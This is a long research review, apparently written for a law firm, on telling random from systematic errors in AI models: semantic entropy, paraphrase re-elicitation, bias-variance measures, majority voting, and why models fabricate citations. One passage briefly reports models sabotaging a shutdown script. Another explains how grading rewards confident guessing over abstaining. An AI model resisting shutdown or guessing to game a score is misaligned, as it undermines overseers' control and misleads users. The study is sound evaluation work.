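Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They took 15 samples for each question, plus the model's top answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across four open models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Scores can fall below 0.5, the level of chance, because correct answers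 sometimes vary a little, which makes them look less certain than a repeated mistake.

The way the researchers selected the errors almost guarantees this failure. The fact that other methods also did worse is more informative. A classifier trained on the model's internal state, which does not depend on repeated answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.86, down from between 0.86 and 0.96. Errors that the model repeats seem to resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

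Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many fixed errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of errors.

Pawar and colleagues' results on newer models support the same conclusion. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 across seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong produced a single cluster and therefore a score of zero.

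The highest of those figures probably overstates the problem. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if their numerical representations were similar enough, instead of checking entailment. The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts, where a wrong name or figure hardly changes the overall similarity. When they used the same similarities without clustering the answers, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on those summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the clustering had hidden some of the variation. The sets are also small, with 30 to 200 questions each. Even so, a score near zero from a current model is weak evidence that an answer is right.

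### The re-elicitation test

The test that Kim and colleagues propose starts from a question, its correct answer and a wrong answer from the model:

1. Write about ten paraphrases of the question that keep its meaning and add no hints.
2. Put each one to the model, at a low temperature or with random sampling turned off.
3. Grade each response as correct, wrong, or an expression of uncertainty.
4. Label the original error. It is recoverable if any response is correct. If none is correct, the label is "expressed uncertainty" when at least one response expresses doubt, and "persistent" when every response is confidently wrong.

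For the deadline error, one paraphrase might be "A court gave judgment on March 3. If the losing party has 30 days to appeal, what is the last day?" Adding "remember that March has 31 days" would spoil the test, because the model might get the date right only with that reminder. Kim and colleagues checked their paraphrases for such help by measuring how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. On average, the change was close to zero.

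Their full experiment was much larger than the short version they recommend. They ran factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had 30 paraphrases, up to four instructions and five sampling settings, for up to 600 combinations. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels were also more stable than the answers. Llama gave identical text under different sampling settings only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time.

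An error is "persistent" only under the conditions tried. If the model answers correctly when given one more paraphrase, the error becomes recoverable, and later wrong answers don't change that. The measured share of persistent errors is therefore an upper limit.

Testing ten paraphrases can easily miss a recoverable error. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly on only 17% of the 30 variants, and Llama on only 13%. If each paraphrase were an independent try with those odds, all ten would fail about 16% of the time for Gemma (0.83¹⁰) and 25% for Llama (0.87¹⁰). At these rates, majority voting over the paraphrases would also usually pick a wrong answer.

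The instructions had a large effect on the labels:

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one that permits "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Nearly all the change is from persistent error to expressed uncertainty, a label that requires only one expression of doubt. A tester should therefore give a model permission to abstain before concluding that it is committed to a false answer. The share of recoverable errors barely changed, so this permission did little for questions that the models could sometimes answer.

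### How well other methods detect and correct each type

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. These are the averages for the methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty:

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
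|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with permission to abstain | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer only | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, with permission to abstain | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction is the strongest result. These methods fixed 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the persistent ones, a large gap compared with the variation of about 7 or 8 percentage points between methods. The differences in detection are much less certain. Miss rates varied between methods by 21 to 34 points, so 34.2% and 35.6% are effectively the same. The 50.4% figure also covers only the 4% of errors that stayed persistent after the models were allowed to abstain.

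The correction result is arguably circular for methods that reword the question, because Kim and colleagues define persistent errors as those that rewording cannot fix. They point out that the gap also appears with methods that do no rewording, including some that change the model's internal computation. This resolves most of the concern, though a question that a model still gets wrong after hundreds of attempts is likely to be hard for any method.

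Only methods that supply outside knowledge, such as retrieval, corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20%. That is low for methods that should supply the missing fact, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often did not contain it. They recommend rewording the question before adding outside knowledge. Rewording had not been tried in most of the papers in their audit that called for outside knowledge.

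### From small models to current ones

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are small by current standards, and their shares of each error type probably do not carry over to the models a law firm would use. Kim and colleagues also tested three other open models, Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, to check whether about ten paraphrases are enough. The curves were similar, which supports the procedure more than it supports the error shares.

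Current models have often learned the facts they persistently get wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemma 3 12B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it supply the answer. They then asked four questions about the same fact without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig in one direction, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in the other.

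The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

The 25% to 33% is not a rate of persistent errors, because Calderon and colleagues required a model to pass all four questions, while Kim and colleagues count an error as recoverable after a single correct response. The 95% to 98% is based on Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to train on, and would surely be lower for obscure court judgments. But the study shows that a model can fail on a fact it has stored, and that rewording the question may not be enough to bring the fact out.

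The instructions in Kim and colleagues' experiment asked for short answers, and one said "No explanation", so the models had little room to work through intermediate steps. Anyone testing a current assistant should therefore repeat the paraphrases at a higher effort setting before calling an error persistent, especially when the question is about a deadline.

### Reading the two tests together

For a question with one correct answer, the results of repeating and rewording fall into three main patterns, leaving aside responses that express doubt:

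| Pattern | Example from the law firm | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right | April 2 on some attempts, April 1 on others | The model can produce the correct answer but does not do so reliably |
| Never right, with varying answers | A different year for *Harlan* each time | The error is both arbitrary and persistent, and the model has no stable answer to give |
| Never right, with one fixed answer | April 1 on every attempt | Something makes the model favor one false answer, and semantic entropy gives no warning |

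Repetition alone cannot separate the patterns. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that small open models repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with "a big school project". The models got some of them wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers exceeded the researchers' threshold for high certainty. The researchers found such errors with three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy.

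Someone who only repeated the child's version of such a question could get the same wrong answer ten times and conclude that the model does not know the fact, when asking the plain question would show that it does. The same confident mistakes tended to appear in both of the settings tried, so they were not just noise. For Llama on trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of its errors. Both settings add more context than a paraphrase should, so the experiment does not show how often a strict rewording would help.

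If each paraphrase gets only one response, a correct answer might be due to the new wording or to chance. Asking the original question and each paraphrase ten times helps to settle which. If the original always gives April 1 and one paraphrase always gives April 2, the wording is responsible. If both give a mixture of the two dates, the error comes largely from sampling.

A fixed wrong answer is the hardest to notice because it stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, which makes it look reliable. The best check is an outside record, such as the court's own database or a calendar. If there is none, asking a different model can help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's fixed errors. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

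An error that recurs each time may also come from the context, as when the prompt includes last year's list of court holidays. Rewording the question won't remove the error, but asking again with the correct list would reveal the cause.

### Why neither test shows a capability loss

Both tests describe only how a model behaves now, so without a baseline they cannot show whether it has become worse. If the assistant gets a deadline wrong in all ten paraphrases in May, it may have done the same in March. If the error is recoverable and the assistant is right on two paraphrases out of ten, it may always have been right on two, or it may have been right on all ten before the April update.

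Semantic entropy can fall even as a model becomes less accurate, so someone who tracked only entropy could mistake a harmful update for an improvement. Suppose that before the update, ten answers to the deadline question split into five for April 2, the correct date, three for April 1 and two for April 3. The entropy was 1.03 nats. After the update, all ten answers are April 1. The entropy has fallen to zero, and the share of correct answers has fallen from 50% to zero.

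If the firm saved its ten paraphrases and the March responses as a baseline, it can rerun the paraphrases under the same settings and compare the number of correct answers. A drop from nine to one would be hard to attribute to chance. But it would show a change on only one question, and the update might have improved the assistant on a dozen others. To show that the assistant has become worse at deadlines, the firm would have to test it on many different ones.

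## Separating random from systematic error across many tasks

Suppose the law firm writes 100 deadline questions and asks the assistant each one 30 times. Of the 3,000 answers, 360 are wrong, the same 12% that the paralegal found after the update. The assistant might miss nearly every question three or four times out of 30, or it might get 12 questions wrong every time and the other 88 right. In the first case, asking again after a wrong answer usually gives the right date. In the second it never does, and the firm should look for what those 12 questions have in common, such as a court holiday.

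Statisticians separate systematic from random error by splitting error into squared bias, the part that repeats in the same direction, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Traditionally, they train a model several times and compare the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead ask one fixed, trained model the same question many times. A firm that rents its assistant can use only this second method.

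### Splitting the error on one question

Suppose a multiple-choice version of the deadline question offers April 1, April 2 and April 3, and April 2 is correct. In ten attempts, the assistant picks April 1 three times, April 2 five times and April 3 twice.

We can write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen date and a 0 for the others. The correct answer is (0, 1, 0). The Brier score, one of several error measures that allow this split, adds up the squared differences between an answer's numbers and those of the correct answer. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1 + 1 = 2. Half the answers are wrong, so the average error is 1.00.

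The average of the ten answers is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Squared bias is the distance from this average to the correct answer:

$$0.3^2 + (0.5 - 1)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38$$

Variance is the average distance from the individual answers to their own average. That distance is 0.78 for April 1, 0.38 for April 2 and 0.98 for April 3, so

$$0.3(0.78) + 0.5(0.38) + 0.2(0.98) = 0.62$$

The two parts add up to 1.00, the total error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that is variance the error-incoherence. For a set of questions, they add up the variances, add up the errors, and divide:

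$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

| Ten answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 3 April 1, 2 April 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 right, 1 April 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 right, 9 April 1 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10 April 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same variance, because in both the assistant departs from its usual answer once in ten attempts. Their error-incoherence is very different because their total error is very different. A high value therefore means that most of a model's error is inconsistent, even if the model makes few errors and its answers vary little.

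### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked how AI systems will fail as they take on harder work. A system's errors would show up as bias if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and as variance if it behaved erratically, which they compare to an industrial accident.

They took at least 30 samples per question on four kinds of task. GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, the first of graduate-level science and the second of general knowledge. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real software bugs, and the researchers ran each task 30 times and recorded which tests the code passed each time. The fourth kind was safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples placed before the question, using ten sets of examples with three samples each.

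The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. All of them date from 2025, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current models.

When the researchers grouped questions by how much reasoning the models produced, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across these tasks. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy.

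This doesn't show that more reasoning causes erratic errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions, not the models. An attempt may also run long because the model has already gone back and forth between two options.

When Hägele and colleagues raised the effort setting, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The law firm would therefore be making a mistake if it lowered that setting to get more consistent deadlines.

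### Why the measure can rise as a model improves

The results for model size are weaker. Error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions as Qwen3 models got larger, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. They still concluded that larger, more capable models are often more incoherent.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that the formula alone can produce this trend. The main results use an error measure based on the logarithms of probabilities instead of the Brier score. In the size comparisons, each sample is a single letter, so the chosen option has probability 1 and the rest have 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the researchers replace each 0 with 10⁻¹² before averaging the logarithms.

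If eight of nine answers are correct, the average log-probability is about −3 for the correct option and −25 for the wrong one. Converting these averages back into probabilities makes the correct option about two billion times as likely as the wrong one. The "average answer" is therefore almost exactly the correct one, so the bias is almost zero and the question's whole error counts as variance. This happens whenever the correct answer is clearly the most common one, however rarely the model gets it wrong.

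Graham and colleagues ran invented sets of nine answers through the original code. The last column below applies the Brier formula from the deadline example to the same counts:

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, original code | Error-incoherence, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
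| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a higher incoherence score than one that picks evenly among the three options. The Brier version has the same tendency but is less extreme. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its Brier error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy, as the first two rows show.

Adding up results across many questions doesn't remove the problem. Under the original measure, the combined score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, a small model might answer one question correctly 8 times out of 10 and give the same wrong answer to another all 10 times. Its score is 2/12, or 0.17. A larger model answers the first question correctly 9 times out of 10 and the second all 10 times. It makes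 1 error instead of 12 and varies its answers less, but it scores 1/1, the maximum.

Graham and colleagues then re-analyzed the original data with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often a model fails a question it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures of how erratic the models were fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same was true on GPQA.

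This objection to the claim about size is convincing, but it weakens the finding about reasoning length much less. Accuracy was lower on questions with long reasoning, which should have reduced the measure, and accuracy was nearly equal in the comparison within questions.

### How the original authors have responded

The authors do not appear to have replied publicly to Graham and colleagues, but they did respond to an earlier critique by RobertM (2026), *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong. RobertM objected that the paper's "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, since a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also considered the results on size mixed at best.

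One author, replying under the post, agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He argued that the measure is meant to describe the share of error that comes from variance, regardless of the total error. He called its relationship with model size complex and its relationship with task length "extremely robust".

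That defense is also a partial answer to Graham and colleagues. If a model is right eight times out of nine, its one error is a departure from what it usually does, so a score near 1 is a reasonable description of that error but a misleading one of the model.

Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that two of three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of these is a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. The other uses networks of at most about 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a simple optimization program. The third setting, which uses actual language models, gave mixed results.

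### Varying answers that are not errors of reasoning

Even a perfectly consistent system can give different answers to an ambiguous question. If the firm asks for "30 days from March 3" without saying whether March 3 counts as the first day, both April 1 and April 2 are defensible. An evaluator who accepts only April 2 will attribute variance to the assistant that was caused by the question's wording.

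Graham and colleagues give a more serious example, in which researchers told models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. Some models often sabotaged the shutdown script, but this behavior largely disappeared in a later test that made clear which instruction took priority.

Indifference has a similar effect. In one experiment, researchers made models choose between saving lives in different countries, and the choices varied. When other researchers offered a neutral option, GPT-4o took it every time.

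To rule out both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the responses so that no one could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. Their score is the entropy of these groups, calculated like semantic entropy but with groups based on incompatible positions instead of different meanings.

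Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats, close to the score of zero that a model would get if it never contradicted itself. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on narrow data scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher, and a few of them had also become worse at school arithmetic.

The low scores suggest that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from the questions. They don't establish that current models are consistent on hard tasks, because Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions with little room for disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that the answers they consider clear-cut may be the ones developers already train models to give. The score also doesn't measure whether a model's position is right.

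### Evidence that many errors repeat

Other recent experiments found more repetition than the "hot mess" label suggests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took two Qwen3 models and switched their reasoning mode on and off without changing the weights. He then measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a problem has *n* wrong answers and *n*ₐ of them give answer *a*, this chance is

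$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the deadline example, three of the five wrong answers are April 1 and two are April 3, so *C* = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4.

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and two model sizes. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51. A reasoning model fails fewer and probably harder problems, which could have made the comparison unfair. But the result held on problems that both modes had failed at least twice, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

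This result is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter. The measures also differ. If the correct answer is April 2, and a model gives it six times out of ten and answers April 1 the other four times, Althoubi's measure is 1 because the wrong answers all match. The original error-incoherence measure is close to 1 because the most common answer is right.

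*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. When a model got the first version wrong, it was more likely to get the second wrong too, by a factor that ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the model rather than chance.

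Differences in difficulty can make errors repeat on the same questions even when the agent has no false belief. Suppose an agent never fails on half the questions and fails at random 60% of the time on the other half. After one error on a question, the chance of a second is 60%, compared with 17% after a success, a ratio of 3.5. Higher ratios are better evidence of something systematic, but they show only that failure repeats, not that the agent makes the same mistake each time.

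*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) fills question templates with different values and finds that failures cluster on a few of those values. Sampling each question more times makes it easier to tell these clusters from occasional slips. For the firm, this is a good reason to check which deadlines the assistant misses before looking at the overall percentage.

### When a majority vote helps

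The split between bias and variance matters most when someone tries to reduce errors by asking the same question several times. Averaging five independent answers to the deadline question would cut the variance from 0.62 to 0.12 but leave the squared bias at 0.38, so the error would fall from 1.00 to about 0.50. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini on GPQA and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change.

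A majority vote is more common than averaging, and it can make things worse. If each of five independent attempts is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least three are right is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For a question the assistant gets right 60% of the time, this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so the vote raises the success rate to about 68%. For a question it gets right 30% of the time, this gives 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 = 0.163, so the vote lowers the success rate to about 16%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would fall from 45% to about 42%.

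The calculation assumes that all the wrong answers agree, so the right answer needs three votes. If no two wrong answers matched, two correct votes out of five would win, and voting would raise the 30% rate to 47%. The benefit therefore depends on how often the wrong answers agree, and Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning makes them agree more. With reasoning, this also matters for fewer problems, because the share that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% in his comparisons.

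Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the harm from voting on 198 GPQA questions, with 64 samples for each. Voting lowered the success rate on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because success rates on a few questions rose a great deal. Both models are small and old, and they struggle with these questions, so voting would probably hurt a current model on far fewer of them. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones.

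Agreement among the answers doesn't reliably show which kind of question the user has. Bahuguna found that even on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time. The firm would do better to test the assistant on past deadlines with known answers, and to vote only on the types it usually gets right. Voting also requires that an attempt can be repeated without consequences, which is true of calculating a deadline but not of filing an appeal.

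### A pattern of error, whatever the subject

These formulas don't depend on what the options mean. If we replaced April 1, 2 and 3 with three judges and asked which one wrote an opinion, the same pattern of ten answers would give the same bias and variance. "Random" and "systematic" describe how errors are distributed over repeated attempts, whether the errors are about facts or calculations.

A capability loss can also produce either random or systematic errors. The April update could have raised the error rate from 4% to 12% by increasing the temperature, which would mainly add variance, or by putting a wrong rule about court holidays into the system prompt, which would mainly add bias. A five-way vote might remove many of the errors caused by the higher temperature, but not those caused by the wrong rule.

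## Why models fabricate facts and citations

*Harlan v. Port Meridian Freight* appears nowhere in the assistant's training text, so its invention needs a different explanation from a common misconception, which a model can copy from that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses at facts it could not learn, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

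### Generating valid text is at least as hard as judging it

The argument starts with a test in which a program has to judge whether statements are valid. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random.

Any language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. The program counts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

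$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The terms are:

- err, the probability that the model generates a falsehood
- err_iiv, the share of the "is it valid" test that the program gets wrong
- |*V*|/|*E*|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong
- δ, the calibration error, which compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with how often the source produces them

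The proof covers two mistakes the program can make, one of which is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the program accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore generates the falsehoods that the program accepts at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

The program may also reject a valid statement. If the model is well calibrated, the statements below the threshold have about the same total probability in the model as in the source. Each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| in the model, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of the probability below the threshold must belong to falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

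Suppose a base model, meaning one that has only gone through pretraining, has no information about a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The program rejects them all. It is right about the falsehoods and wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then

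$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 0.997$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.997.

The theorem is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers make mistakes. Spelling follows patterns, so a program can learn to tell good spelling from bad, and base models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern that a program could learn in order to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Errors also occur when a pattern exists but the model is the wrong kind to capture it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind"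 or "his mind" comes next.

Miscounted letters are a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and reached the correct answer, 1. The firm's wrong deadlines probably resemble this error more than the invented case, since the rules for counting days are a pattern that a model can learn.

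The proof does not depend on the model producing one word at a time, so the same bound would apply to a model that produced whole paragraphs at once. Krishnamurthy's point that an early error affects everything after it may still explain why a false answer grows more detailed.

### Facts that appear only once in training

A model's error rate on facts without a pattern depends on how many of those facts are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how many there are from the number of facts that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the records, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

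Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question *c*. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 0.20. If δ is zero, the bound is

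$$0.200 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \times 18.42}{10{,}000} \approx 0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.180$$

The model will therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, if people come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method would have an error rate of at most 20.1% here, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. They usually summarize the result as a singleton rate of 20% leading to a hallucination rate of at least 20%, which is a good approximation only for very large collections. With one million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%, and with 1,000 there is no guaranteed minimum.

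The 20 million singletons provide an estimate of how often a question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared in the training text. The model won't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since it may well have memorized an obituary it processed only once.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that facts are random and unrelated to one another, and models can make fewer errors when this assumption doesn't hold. For example, the year of a judgment can be partly predicted from the volume of law reports that contains it.

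### Why the bound covers only base models

The bound also requires δ to be small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because the program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −log *p*. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. If *L*(*s*) is the resulting average penalty, then

$$\delta = \left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1}$$

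If δ is not zero, some small change in *s* would lower the penalty, so training has not yet reached its goal.

Post-training has different goals, and it can make δ large. A model that always answers "I don't know", for example, makes no errors. If the source in the birthday example always gives the date, it assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0, while the model assigns it 1, so δ is 1. The two valid responses are now the true date and "I don't know", and the bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1. Because this is negative, the bound does not rule out an error rate of zero.

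Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward.

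A large δ means that the model no longer imitates the source, which is not necessarily a fault. A model that declines to answer whenever it lacks a fact should differ from a source that always supplies one. It can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, with confidence that matches how often it is right.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem. A base model would learn how often writers say they don't know something, but what those writers did not know has little to do with what is missing from the model's training.

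### How grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, and to some extent it does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, even when *p* is 1%.

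"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a response that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" response containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), the average score for answering is

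$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which does not follow from the formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

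Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Neither model had been told of any penalty. The last column below applies a penalty of 3 to their results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −209.8 |
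| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −46.4 |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points lower than o4-mini's because it declined to answer more often. o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini could produce at least as many correct answers. A customer who moved from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini might still report the lower accuracy as a capability loss.

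The case that choosing models by accuracy favors those that guess is convincing, but it does not show how much of the fabrication in current models comes from such choices. Other pressures could have the same effect, such as human raters' preference for confident answers over admissions of ignorance.

### Signals inside the model

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if its network distinguishes what it has learned from what it has not. Researchers look for this distinction in features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognizable, such as a language or a topic. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active for films, cities, songs and athletes the models could recall facts about, and other features that were active for names they could not recall facts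 about.

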